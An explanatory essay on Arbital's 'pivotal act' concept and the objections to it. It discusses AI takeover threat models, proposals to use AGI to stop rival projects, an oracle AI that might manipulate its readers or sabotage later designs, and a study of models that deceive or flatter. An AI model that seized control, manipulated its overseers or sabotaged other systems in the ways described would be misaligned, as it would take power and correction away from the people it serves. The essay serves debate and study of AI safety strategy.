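# Why curing cancer is not a pivotal act: Arbital's non-pivotal examples and the objections to them

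## What Arbital means by a pivotal act

In AI safety, a pivotal act is an action that makes a large positive difference a billion years later. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote up the term in 2015 for the reference site Arbital. His entry, *Pivotal act*, lists events that do not qualify, starting with curing cancer and then proving the Riemann Hypothesis. Yudkowsky does not doubt that a cure would be good, but he notes that it "didn't resolve the alignment problem". The list makes sense only to a reader who knows what that problem is and why he considers it so important.

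Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The alignment problem is the problem of building powerful AI that reliably does what its makers or humanity would want. Yudkowsky expects AGI to arrive before anyone has solved this problem, and he expects an unaligned AGI, one whose goals conflict with human survival or welfare, to be capable of killing everyone. Competition between companies or states to build AGI makes this worse, because a team that stops to check its work may lose its lead to one that doesn't, and one careless team is enough to cause disaster. Even if a careful team finishes first, that only delays the danger unless something keeps the others from finishing later.

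### The definition and its revision in 2021

The counterpart of a pivotal act is an existential catastrophe, an event that makes a large negative difference a billion years later. Yudkowsky's usual example is an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, which improves itself and then turns everything it can ever reach into paperclips. He contrasts this with a mass malfunction in which robotic cars run down pedestrians. That would be horrible, but humanity would carry on, so he does not count it as an existential catastrophe. Pivotal acts and existential catastrophes together make up the "astronomically significant events".

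The word "pivotal" used to cover both good and bad events. In the older wording, an event was pivotal if it settled a win or a loss, drastically changed the odds of either, or changed the conditions that would later decide between them. An AI takeover therefore counted as pivotal, and so did a rescue from one. Rob Bensinger of MIRI found this confusing because his answer to how hard pivotal acts tend to be depended heavily on whether destroying the world counted, which he thought looked far easier than saving it. In November 2021, with Yudkowsky's agreement, he edited the page to match what researchers already meant in conversation. The new wording limited the term to good events that upset the gameboard, either by settling a win or by making one much more likely. LessWrong, the discussion forum that now hosts the page, still had this wording in July 2026.

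The old usage still leaves some doubt about what the term covers. *Pivotal act*, a set of outside notes on Issa Rice's wiki, lists among the points to clarify whether the term also includes destroying the world.

### Why Yudkowsky guards the term

Yudkowsky calls "pivotal act" a guarded term, meaning that he keeps it narrow because he expects people to stretch it. He is thinking of cases where someone shows that an event matters less than its advocates had thought, and the advocates, reluctant to give it up, argue that it is still "relevant" by some indirect route.

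In his example on Arbital, a funder who fears that advanced AI will wipe out humanity offers money for "AI safety". Making something smarter than its makers safe is very hard, and an applicant cannot know in advance whether the attempt will make any progress. The applicant is much more comfortable writing a paper on how robotic cars put truckers out of work, because they know how to finish it. So they write that paper and then connect it to the funder's worry by arguing that unemployment slows economic growth, slow growth makes countries more hostile to each other, and hostile countries find it harder to avoid an AI arms race.

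Yudkowsky objects that even if every link in that chain holds, it establishes only a non-zero effect on humanity's long-run prospects, and the funder wanted a game-changing one. He calls this a bait-and-switch, because the prospect of extinction attracts money that then pays for research academics would have done anyway. He grants that nobody would need a guarded definition if they could put solid numbers on how each project affects the final outcome. He thinks that is unlikely, so he uses a qualitative distinction instead.

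The narrow definition also matters to engineers. Yudkowsky wants to know whether a limited AGI, built only to carry out a bounded task, could be much safer than an AGI with open-ended goals and still do something pivotal. Safety alone is trivial to achieve. He points out that Google Maps is safe, and so is a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it. If "pivotal" were defined loosely enough, Google Maps would also count because it helps researchers drive to work faster, and the question about limited AGI would no longer be worth asking.

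### What is on the lists

Yudkowsky sorts his examples under four headings.

| Heading | Entries |
|---|---|
| Existential catastrophes | An unaligned AI takes over the universe. A brain scan fine enough to show synaptic vesicles reveals the algorithms of the cortex and cerebellum, and an unaligned brain-like AI soon follows. |
| Potential pivotal acts | Enhancement of human intelligence so strong that the best enhanced people are clearly smarter than anyone unenhanced. A limited AGI that uploads people and runs them at speeds closer to an AI's. A limited AGI that prevents all hostile superintelligences from arising, ideally only for a time and with acceptable collateral damage. A limited AGI whose nanotechnology gives its operators a direct route to one of these. |
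| Not astronomically significant | Curing cancer. Proving the Riemann Hypothesis. A very expensive method of adding the equivalent of 5 IQ points, unreliable for anyone already highly intelligent. Earning a billion dollars by trading shares. Robotic cars that make drivers' skills less valuable, while central-bank mistakes and labour rules keep the drivers from finding new work. |
| Borderline | A single world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies. A widely used gene therapy that lifts everyone to an IQ equivalent of at least 120. |

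Raising human intelligence appears under three of the four headings. An unreliable gain of five IQ points is insignificant, a gene therapy that gives everyone an IQ of at least 120 is borderline, and creating people well beyond the present maximum is potentially pivotal. The classification depends on how much the change affects who can work on the alignment problem. The gene therapy would produce many more capable people but no one smarter than the smartest people alive, which may be why Yudkowsky classifies it as borderline.

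### Fifty researchers at 10,000 times normal speed

In the worked example behind the entry about uploading, a team has an AI that carries out instructions, but has barred it from modelling human minds in any detail. The AI can still design and build molecular nanotechnology. The team asks for a device that scans human brains and runs them as software, fast and with as little error as possible, and the AI works out how to build one without simulating whole brains as test cases. The team then uploads fifty human researchers and runs them at 10,000 times normal speed.

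At that rate a century of thought takes less than four days. A calendar year gives each researcher 10,000 years.

Uploading the fifty does not save the world by itself, because they still have to solve the alignment problem, and Yudkowsky says they might not. He counts the act as pivotal because it gives them practically unlimited time to check their work, when they would otherwise have to rush in an equal-speed race with everyone else. The best strategy changes drastically once they are uploaded. The world would also have had no uploads without the AI, so its contribution does not disappear among many similar ones. Yudkowsky thinks the extra time alone could plausibly make the difference between an AI that achieves nearly all the value the future could hold and one that achieves almost none.

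That judgement rests on the assumption that alignment research mainly needs more long, unhurried, step-by-step thought. If progress depends instead on experiments with real AI systems, speeding up the researchers helps less, because the experiments don't run any faster, and the case for calling the act pivotal is weaker.

### Three meanings in circulation

People now use "pivotal act" in at least three ways, and the differences cause a good deal of talking past one another.

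The official definition requires a large difference in a billion years, so nobody can apply it literally until long afterwards. The gloss about upsetting the gameboard is easier to use because it concerns the odds at the time of the act. An act can meet one standard without meeting the other. If the fifty researchers raise the chance of success from 10% to 90% and then fail anyway, they have upset the gameboard but made no good difference a billion years later. A chance meeting that starts a student on the path to solving alignment would make an enormous difference, but nobody at the time would have reason to say it had upset the gameboard. Yudkowsky's examples mostly follow the gameboard sense.

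The term is popularly used in a narrower sense, to mean using AI to stop every rival project. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), the researcher Andrew Critch, who opposes the idea, describes a team using a safe AGI to force all the others to close. His sequel, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), describes a pivotal act more broadly, as a single world-changing act big enough to turn humanity off a dangerous path. Mayer (2023), in *Pivotal Acts might Not be what You Think they are*, reports that many people understand the term even more crudely, as roughly "deploy AGI to take over the world". Shutting down rivals fits one entry on Yudkowsky's list, the prevention of hostile superintelligences, but not human intelligence enhancement, which doesn't involve stopping anyone.

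In *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* (2022), Raymond Arnold (Raemon on LessWrong) complained that people had begun using "pivotal act" for anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. He had only started hearing the term in 2020. It spread quickly after MIRI began publishing a series of transcribed conversations in late 2021, starting with *Ngo and Yudkowsky on alignment difficulty*. Arnold suspected that most people had picked it up from context and never read the Arbital page.

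Not everyone who replied to Arnold agreed that the term deserved protecting. One reader stopped reading the Arbital page partway through, irritated that it presented what was probably the private vocabulary of half a dozen people at MIRI as the settled usage of a field. Another blamed the wording, saying that "pivotal act" sounds like something a journalist would say and invites exaggeration. This commenter suggested "gigayear benefit" as an uglier name that people would be less likely to borrow.

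### Whether delay counts

Bensinger added a needed qualification to Arnold's complaint in a comment under the post. A delay can be a pivotal act if it comes with some way of turning the extra years into a good long-term outcome. For example, six years of delay is enough if a second plan is sure to succeed provided humanity survives for six years after AGI arrives. Without such a plan, people must be able to extend the delay for as long as they need. Bensinger said the acts he had seen Yudkowsky propose were of this kind, and he preferred them because forecasts that someone will do something very novel within a set number of years so often turn out wrong. The reply to him was that the people who stretched the term had no second plan, and that when challenged in person they seemed to realise for the first time that they needed one.

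A LessWrong discussion in November 2021 had already centered on the same point. One participant argued that nuclear strikes on every semiconductor factory on earth would not be pivotal, because a generation later people would have rebuilt the factories and the world would be back where it started. Another answered that if AI were going to kill everyone within six months to two years, ten more years would mean five to twenty times as long to work on alignment. Both were right on their own assumptions, because the value of a fixed delay depends on how much time there was to begin with and on what people do with the extra time.

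The same test applies to more recent proposals for slowing down. In July 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, called for a deal among the major powers that would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* (2026) that delay would give society more time to prepare and solve the problems involved. To be a pivotal act by Bensinger's standard, the deal would also need a plan likely to solve those problems within the decade, or terms that let the parties extend the slowdown if the problems were still unsolved.

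Thomas Cederborg doubts that even a complete and permanent halt to rival projects would guarantee much time. *Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time* (2024) assumes nearly ideal conditions. A group of people with artificially enhanced minds builds a limited AI that uploads them, removes every outside threat, keeps them sane, and ensures that any later AI they build will pursue exactly the goal they give it. They plan to take as long as they need before launching that later AI, a "sovereign" that would act on its own across the whole world. They can launch it by majority vote, and they can also vote to take away members' say.

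Then the most recently enhanced members notice that the last round of enhancement has changed their values. If the others find out, these members will lose their votes and any influence over the details of the sovereign AI. Their best chance is to persuade everyone to launch soon, using a popular proposal that nobody has yet examined properly. They are also the cleverest people in the group and quite possibly the most persuasive. The pressure to rush comes entirely from within the group. Cederborg also gives a simpler example, in which a launch needs two-thirds of the vote in a referendum. A majority has enough votes today but is shrinking every year, so it decides to act while it still can.

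He admits that every detail he adds makes the scenario less likely. But he needs only one plausible case to show that stopping the competition isn't always enough to make things safe. He doesn't estimate how often it would fall short. The argument also applies to Yudkowsky's fifty researchers, whose centuries of thinking time are useful only as long as they agree to keep using them.

Cederborg originally titled his post "A Pivotal Act AI might not buy a lot of time". John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objected that an act that does not buy ample time is not pivotal. Cederborg replied that Arbital counts its uploading example as a pivotal act even though the researchers may fail, and another commenter, Martin Randall, urged him to keep the title because he had used the phrase correctly. Cederborg changed it anyway because it implied that launching the limited AI had been a good thing,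 which he had meant to leave open. With the competition gone, a hurried group might succeed in building an AI with a badly chosen goal, and he thinks some such goals would lead to outcomes far worse than extinction.

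## Why curing cancer or proving a theorem does not count

Yudkowsky explains the cancer example in one parenthesis, saying that a cure is good but leaves the alignment problem unsolved. He writes only "ditto" beside the Riemann Hypothesis. Readers have to piece together the argument from the rest of his Arbital entry.

1. The danger comes from every project that is able to build an unaligned AGI.
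2. A cure for cancer leaves those projects with the same means and the same motives as before.
3. If a cure does affect the risk, it does so through something very large, such as the world's wealth or the goodwill between countries, to which a great many other things also contribute.
4. A cure therefore barely changes the odds that the arrival of AGI goes well.

Someone who thinks AGI will be harmless or easy to align will reject the starting point and see little use in the idea of a pivotal act. Even people who share Yudkowsky's fears can question the other steps.

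### Dealing until the first ace

Yudkowsky compares AI development to dealing cards from a deck. The aces are superintelligences, red for good and black for bad, and the game ends when the first ace is dealt. The other cards are lesser inventions, such as programs that play chess or trade shares. He uses the comparison to answer people who argue that consumers want voice assistants, so companies will build those instead of general AI. Building a voice assistant doesn't stop anyone from building a general AI later.

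In a deck with 1 red ace, 9 black aces and 40 ordinary cards, each of the ten aces is equally likely to come up first, so the chance that the first ace is red is 10%. With 400 ordinary cards the chance is still 10%, but the first ace takes longer to appear. In a deck with ten aces and N ordinary cards, its average position is (N + 11)/11, which is about 4.6 for the small deck and about 37 for the large one.

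A cure for cancer is an ordinary card. Adding it to the small deck lengthens the average wait for the first ace from 4.64 cards to 4.73 but leaves the chance that the ace is red at 10%. Uploading the fifty researchers, by contrast, changes the colors of the aces. By Yudkowsky's figures, a card of that kind raises the share of red aces from 10% to 90%.

The calculation assumes that the share of red aces stays fixed during the wait, but in reality people work on alignment in the meantime. Suppose each ordinary card gives them enough time to raise that share by half a percentage point. The chance of a good outcome is then about 12% with the small deck and about 28% with the large one, so a long delay helps a lot. But the cure adds only one card to the small deck, which raises the chance by less than a twentieth of a percentage point.

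### What a cure could change

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that a cure would not change the AI projects' means or motives. If an AI company found the cure, it would gain money, prestige and political influence, and investors would have a new reason to fund both it and its competitors. Even the promise of a cure may have some of this effect. On a podcast from the Center for Humane Technology, the physician Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute argues that AI companies are using a false promise about cancer to justify a dangerous race. If superintelligence could cure cancer, anyone who wanted to slow it down would seem to be letting patients die. If she is right, the hope of a cure is already speeding up AI development and leaving less time to make it safe.

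A careful company could instead use its new fortune and reputation to win international limits on AI. *Pivotal acts from Math AIs*, a post on LessWrong, sets out such a plan for an AI that only proves theorems. Its owners would use it to make about $100 billion, pay for an international organisation that watches for dangerous AGI research, and then build support for a ban. One commenter replied that this was really two plans, one to get rich and another to spend the money on saving the world.

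The same reply works for cancer. The ban would be the pivotal act, and money from any other source would pay for it just as well. Yudkowsky also lists earning a billion dollars on the stock market as an insignificant event, presumably for this reason.

Yudkowsky's objection about large pools applies to most of the other indirect routes. He writes that many strained arguments for calling something pivotal treat it as an input to some general good that has many other inputs. Suppose a richer and friendlier world would raise the chance of a good outcome by five percentage points, and a cure for cancer supplied a fiftieth of that improvement. The cure would then raise the chance by a tenth of a percentage point.

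The objection fails if the share is large. A cure that made one careful company rich enough to buy most of the world's AI chips could change the odds a good deal. But someone would have to argue for that particular chain of events, and most of the argument would be about the chips. A cure might also save the life of the person who goes on to solve alignment, or of the person who builds the first unaligned AGI, and nobody could tell in advance which was more likely.

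### From 50% to 51%

Yudkowsky applies the same standard to a card that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51%. He calls it highly desirable but not pivotal, because the game stays the same. This sounds odd coming from him, since if a black ace kills everyone, one percentage point would save 80 million of the 8 billion people now alive in expectation, before counting future generations.

His answer is about where to look for projects, not a claim that the one point has little value. He thinks people often neglect hugely important problems because working on them is frightening, and that those who get past the fear may find opportunities much larger than one point. Without solid numbers to compare projects, he relies on the guarded definition to keep people from settling for more comfortable work.

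Yudkowsky himself says the advice to look for something bigger depends on there being neglected opportunities that people can make progress on. If there are none, a reliable gain of one point is the best option available, and it would be a mistake to reject it for not being pivotal. Several such gains might also add up, and critics of the whole framing start from this point.

### Harmless results from dangerous systems

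A cure for cancer would still be important. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares urge people who care about the sick to speed up gene therapy, cancer vaccines and narrow AI for medical research. They object only to racing towards superintelligence to find cures, because they expect superintelligence to kill everyone, including the patients.

A system that can cure cancer may be dangerous even though the cure is not. In *Do we need to build God to cure cancer?* (2026), the journalist Jerusalem Demsas asks whether people would want to live with an AI powerful enough to cure the disease. The answer depends on what else the system can do and what it is trying to achieve. An AI that can run a whole research programme, raise money and direct laboratories could do more harm than a narrow tool that predicts how drugs bind to proteins.

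The Riemann Hypothesis is a long-standing example of the same point. LessWrong's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* describes a scenario, possibly first proposed by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which someone asks an AI to prove the hypothesis and it turns all the matter in the solar system into computing hardware, killing everyone in the process. The goal is harmless, but the AI destroys the world because more hardware helps it reach the goal. A task like this could be a poor choice for a limited AGI, because its designers might have to build something powerful enough to be dangerous, and other AGI projects would be just as threatening after it succeeded.

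### An oracle that only proves theorems

Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* is a dialogue, partly in note form, about what happens if an AI's builders remove the danger. Its name comes from the standard axioms of set theory. Alice wants an AI that only answers questions, and Bob keeps finding ways it could do harm. She seals it in a chamber on the Moon with a single radio link, and he worries that it will manipulate the people who read its answers. She limits the answers to a few bits, and he replies that even a choice between two policies could steer the world towards a hostile AI.

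Alice finally restricts the machine to proving theorems that people have chosen beforehand. A verifier checks each proof and outputs a 0 or a 1, and then thermite destroys the proof. Bob agrees that this might work, but he now thinks the machine is useless.

Alice suggests asking the AI whether the Riemann Hypothesis is provable. Bob asks how that would save the world. She says the AI could take mathematics further than people would get in two hundred years, and he answers that this would be one more contribution among many. Researchers at MIRI rarely know exactly which theorem they want. Most of their work is thinking up theorems, and waiting for a proof has never delayed them by more than about a week. Alice's AI would advance some fields of mathematics by decades, but theirs by only a week or a month. Alice then proposes letting the AI suggest theorems too, and Bob objects that it could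 use the suggestions to slip something deadly into the design of later AI.

Yudkowsky would welcome a counterexample. *Pivotal acts from Math AIs* quotes him telling the researcher Richard Ngo that if proving some theorem would save the world, building a machine to prove it would "immediately trump everything else". Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro put forward a candidate in *Provably safe systems* (2023), where they propose that AI systems supply machine-checkable proofs that their recommended actions are safe. People could easily check such a proof and rely on it even if they didn't trust the AI that wrote it.

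The hard part is stating the theorem. A proof of safety covers only the properties that people have expressed in mathematics, and it depends on their model of the world being accurate. This is feasible for a small piece of software, but someone who could state precisely what "safe" means for an AI acting freely in the world would already have done much of the work of alignment. A proof machine would still be useful, but it would help with finding proofs, which Bob says was never the bottleneck.

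### The proof of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the points where a certain function equals zero. It implies that the number of primes up to n differs from a simple estimate by at most roughly the square root of n.

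Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Andrew Sutherland of MIT counted 175,187 modules and found that all of them compiled. A day after the release, volunteers certified the proof as correct in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed with two independent tools that Alpöge had proved the standard statement of the hypothesis, and ran the proof through several checkers written in different programming languages. They ran the checks on an inert copy so that malicious code in the original could not interfere. This is close to what Alice had in mind for her verifier.

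But the AI was nothing like her oracle. Alpöge worked on the proof with it for weeks, and it proposed ideas as well as proving what he gave it. In his announcement, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he says he guided them to the right starting point and that Claude far outpaced him near the end. Bob's estimate of a week or a month therefore doesn't apply to this AI. An AI that can think up the theorems could help alignment research much more, but it also has the freedom that worried Bob.

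Taken by itself, the proof fits the "ditto" well. Mathematicians had assumed for decades that the hypothesis was true, and Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, notes that hundreds of papers and books had already explored what would follow from it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that AI had already proved a weaker version with most of the same consequences for number theory. The new ideas in the proof may matter more than the result, but he expects mathematicians to need years to digest them. The proof on 20 November did not take away any project's ability to build an unaligned AGI.

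### What the proof caused and what it revealed

Yudkowsky nevertheless reacted with alarm. In the post that Mowshowitz reproduces, he calls the hypothesis the one mathematical result that people had singled out in advance as the "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". He expects the methods behind the proof to work for anything that can be definitely tested, including making AI better at making AI. He compares the news to a private company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. Weapons need about 90%, so nobody is in immediate danger, but the same production line may be able to enrich it further.

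This is compatible with his list, which classifies events by what they cause. A proof can have too little effect to be pivotal and still be evidence that AGI is close, just as a canary's death warns miners of bad air without making the air worse. Suppose someone gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving within two years, and thought a proof like this was three times as likely if AGI was that close as if it wasn't. After the proof, they should raise the 20% to about 43%.

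How much the proof reveals depends partly on how surprising it was. Mowshowitz reports that the forecasting site Metaculus expected the hypothesis to be resolved around 2035 just before the announcement, and in the 2040s as recently as July. Williams reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof. Yudkowsky also points out that the famous problems AI solved earlier might have been ones that happened to be easy for it. That explanation is less plausible for a problem people had named in advance.

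A theorem proved by a specialised AI would be weaker evidence about AGI than one proved by a general-purpose model. Yudkowsky used to think it plausible that a shallow system could become superhuman at formal proofs while being able to do little else. But he also said, in *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, that good theorem proving was "a hair's breadth away from full AGI". Alpöge used a model from Anthropic's general-purpose Claude family, and Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, notes that the company had not released it. Even so, Williams thinks the ability may not extend far beyond mathematics and code, and imagines models that solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding.

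Josh Snider drew a more hopeful conclusion in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment* (2026). He agrees that AGI is probably close but doesn't think the proof makes disaster more likely. He thinks it is lucky that AI has become superhuman at research before it can act widely in the world. Claude also worked for long periods without supervision, without giving up or trying to steal a solution from Harvard's mathematicians. Snider suggests that an AI that can get through 175,000 files of Lean might also get through the billions of features inside a neural network and help people understand what AI systems are doing.

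The good behaviour is weak evidence, since Snider himself says recent security measures could stop a break-in. The comparison with alignment research has a bigger problem. Claude could search for a proof over several weeks because Lean reliably rejects mistakes, but nobody has a checker like that for whether an AI's goals are good. If Yudkowsky is right that the methods carry over to whatever people can test, they will speed up AI development more readily than alignment. A commenter replying to Snider argued that the proof is excellent news if alignment is about as hard as the Riemann Hypothesis, but much less so if alignment is far harder, because the same AI would already be good at helping to build its successors.

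The alarm the proof caused may still change something. The Korea Daily's *Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported two days after the announcement that Silicon Valley leaders were calling for limits on AI. On 5 December the proof was fifteen days old, and it was too early to know whether those calls would lead to anything or whether Claude could do comparable work on alignment.

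## Does the risk have to fall through a single act?

Yudkowsky wants something pivotal because he thinks time will be short. In his 2021 dialogue with Ngo, he says that in the best case there will be a period of three months to two years when only a few groups have AGI. After that, too many groups will have it, and one of them will scale it up until it destroys the world. He gave a similar figure in a 2022 list of reasons why AGI would kill everyone, saying that two years after the leading group can destroy the world, five other groups will be able to as well.

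The rest of his argument builds on that forecast.

1. Powerful chips are everywhere, and researchers keep improving algorithms and publishing them. If the biggest players all hold back, weaker ones still get to AGI later.
2. The first group's caution protects nobody once a careless one catches up.
3. Somebody therefore has to use the short period before then to stop the others from destroying the world.
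4. Nobody knows how to do that without AGI. If people knew how, they could do it today.
5. The first group must therefore do it with its AGI, which has to be very powerful.

To show how much power he means, Yudkowsky gives the example of an AGI that builds self-replicating nanomachines and melts all the world's GPUs, the chips that AI runs on. He doesn't propose doing this, because too many details would have to go right. He has an easier act in mind, which he doesn't name but describes as equally unacceptable politically.

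### Weak pivotal acts

Yudkowsky says there are no weak pivotal acts, meaning things an AI could do to stop every dangerous project while being too weak to be dangerous itself. The groups running those projects don't want to be stopped, and they are about as capable as the group trying to stop them. An AI that enables one group to stop the others must therefore work out things its owners couldn't, so it is no longer weak enough to be safe. He compares such an AI to a nuclear core, which stays safe only while its operators actively keep it safe. An AI that posted well-informed scientific arguments on social media would be harmless and quite useful, but a rival company would still destroy the world six months later.

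He can't prove that no weak pivotal act exists. His evidence is that people have looked for one without success, and he gives a general reason to expect them to fail. Step 4 is also open to doubt, because some things that people can't do today are impossible for political rather than technical reasons. A worldwide halt to AGI development wouldn't require AGI, and governments might agree to one if they were frightened enough.

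Yudkowsky has since moved in this direction. In a later comment he summed up his message to humanity as "back off and augment", meaning that people should stop and make themselves more intelligent before continuing. Strong intelligence enhancement is on his list of potential pivotal acts, so he still thinks something pivotal has to happen. But people could agree with him about that and reject the idea that an AGI has to do it.

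### Christiano's three routes

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2022) calls the notion of an AI-enabled pivotal act misguided. He agrees that powerful AI has a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity, and that people must get alignment right on the first critical try. But he thinks they can learn a lot from experiments and failures before then, and that aligned AI can shorten the dangerous period in several ways at once.

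- It can speed up alignment research.
- It can demonstrate convincingly how dangerous unaligned AI is.
- It can use up the "free energy" that an unaligned AI would otherwise need to grow explosively.

Christiano uses "free energy" to mean unexploited opportunities. He has written elsewhere that he wants aligned AI to run factories, write software and manage armed forces about as well as unaligned AI could. People could then hold their own against a smaller group that used unaligned AI without restraint. If a hostile AI appeared in such a world, others would presumably have already fixed the security holes and taken the profitable work.

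The demonstration route looks the weakest, even by Christiano's own account. He writes in the same post that the world might well respond in a totally unproductive way even if everyone agreed about the risk.

Bensinger objected to the free-energy route. Even if people could build aligned systems as powerful as the strongest unaligned ones five years after the invention of AGI, he thinks they would still need a pivotal act immediately, because equal power doesn't help when the attacker has the advantage. Christiano replied that terrorists also "just happen not to be able to" kill everyone. As destructive technology spreads, he expects societies to respond with better defences, then with laws and treaties, and perhaps eventually with much stronger world government. He also thought five years was a strange period to choose, because if AI does most of the world's thinking at great speed, far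 more will happen in those five years than in any previous five.

Much of this depends on how suddenly AI becomes powerful. Christiano expects AI to improve itself gradually, by doing research much as people do. He therefore expects weaker systems to contribute a lot to alignment before any system can overpower humanity. If one AI can instead leap far ahead of the others, defences built with the weaker ones may be useless.

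Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who reviewed Christiano's post, showed how such a leap could follow a long smooth period. Christiano had earlier modelled AI progress x as growing in proportion to its own square, dx/dt = kx². The solution is x = 1/(k(T − t)), a smooth curve that becomes infinite at time T. Kosoy suggests two such curves, one for AI that helps researchers in ordinary ways and another for AI designed to improve itself, with actual progress following whichever is higher. If the first has k = 1 and T = 10 years, and the second has k = 4 and T = 7 years, they cross in year 6, when both equal 0.25. Progress then becomes four times as fast, though its level doesn't jump. Someone who extrapolated the first curve in year 5 would expect x to become infinite in five years, but it would take only two.

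### Twenty small measures

Christiano gives no figures, but a made-up calculation shows how the risk could fall without a pivotal act. Suppose the chance of catastrophe starts at 90%, as in the deck with nine black aces and one red, and twenty independent measures each remove 5% of whatever risk remains. After all twenty, 0.95²⁰ or about 36% of the original risk is left, and the chance of a good outcome has risen from 10% to about 68%. The first measure adds the most, 4.5 percentage points, by cutting the risk from 90% to 85.5%.

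In the deck analogy, Christiano thinks that drawing some of the ordinary cards turns a few black aces red.

A cure for cancer still isn't pivotal on this view. It isn't even one of the twenty measures, because it doesn't advance alignment research, demonstrate the danger of unaligned AI, or leave a hostile AI with noticeably fewer opportunities. Christiano's objection matters more for projects that reduce the risk a little. Yudkowsky would tell people working on them to look for something bigger, while Christiano would be happy for them to carry on.

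The 64% figure also depends heavily on the measures being independent. Suppose all twenty rely on people being able to tell when an AI is deceiving them, and there is a 50% chance that people can't. If they can't, all twenty measures achieve nothing, so the expected reduction falls to 32%.

### Layers of defence and a way out

A commenter on *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* thought people should stop using the term because it encourages them to look for heroic actions. He pointed to nuclear power plants, which engineers make safe by intervening at many points and adding layers of protection that keep one failure from causing the next. He thought most safety comes from this kind of work rather than from heroism, and he expected the same of AI. He granted that heroism sometimes works, and that an armed squad could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room and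 shutting down the reactor. He also thought developers may find that aligned systems perform better, which would give them a commercial reason to work on alignment, though he didn't claim this would be enough.

Bensinger replied that these are very general rules about complex systems, and that they don't help people recognize exceptions. AGI is new, and what it does will depend on facts about computer science and how engineers work, so the rarity of past heroes is weak evidence about it. He also suspected that vague plans seem hopeful mainly because nobody has worked out the details.

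The nuclear comparison is also weak because engineers learned much of what they know about reactors from accidents that left most of the world unharmed. If Yudkowsky is right about AGI, nobody could learn from the worst accident, and one company's layers of protection would not protect against a competitor that has none.

Arnold took a position between the two. He thought it plausible that no single act has to do everything, but he wanted to know how a plan would get humanity out of the period of acute danger. Many plans sound somewhat helpful but would not do that, even if people carried out all of them.

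In another invented example, the risk of catastrophe is 10% a year, so the chance of one within thirty years is about 96%. Measures that remove 64% of the risk bring it down to 3.6% a year, a large improvement, but the chance of catastrophe over the thirty years is still about 67%. To do much better, the measures have to keep lowering the risk each year or delay catastrophe long enough for something else to end the risk. The commenter accepted that people should ask where a plan is supposed to end up, but he mostly objected to the assumption that many small changes don't add up.

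Kosoy shares some of Christiano's dislike of the framing, partly because it leads to unproductive political arguments. She prefers the term "AI defense system", which leaves open what form the protection against unaligned AI takes. It could have many parts and run for decades, instead of being a single act. But she still wants aligned AI that is capable enough to be useful in such a system, so her wording gives no new reason to hope that weak AI will be enough.

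### Does AI speed up safety research as much as AI development?

In 2021, Ngo suggested to Yudkowsky that the pivotal act might be alignment research, done by AI faster than people can do it. Yudkowsky answered that this would be one of the most dangerous things to ask for, because the AI would have to write code for other AIs and understand human psychology in great detail. He would rather have it design nanomachines.

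Christiano is more hopeful because people would be able to check the AI's work, and in almost every field checking work is much easier than producing it. He predicted that AI able to double the pace of AI research would also greatly speed up alignment research. Kosoy doubted this because success may be much easier to specify exactly in AI research than in alignment research, which would make it easier to train AI to do AI research.

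By late 2026 AI had come close to Christiano's doubling. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewing about fifteen employees. According to the summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and about 80% of the acceleration is tentatively attributed to AI assistance. On those figures, AI assistance alone has made progress about 1.8 times as fast.

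The estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes models from other companies. Outsiders also can't check much of it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers.

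The speed-up fits Christiano's expectation that AI would begin by contributing to research in ordinary ways. It doesn't rule out a later leap like the one in Kosoy's model, and METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, finds that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. The doubling describes how fast models are improving at tasks with clear answers, so the other half of Christiano's prediction, about alignment research, needs separate evidence.

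Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) provide the best direct evidence in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 ten known problems to fix in other models, including deception, flattery and obedience to prompts designed to get around safety rules. For each problem, Claude searched the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on a single chip, and used the benchmark scores to improve it. The best methods greatly reduced all ten problems while largely preserving the models' general abilities. They also worked on a benchmark Claude hadn't trained against, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

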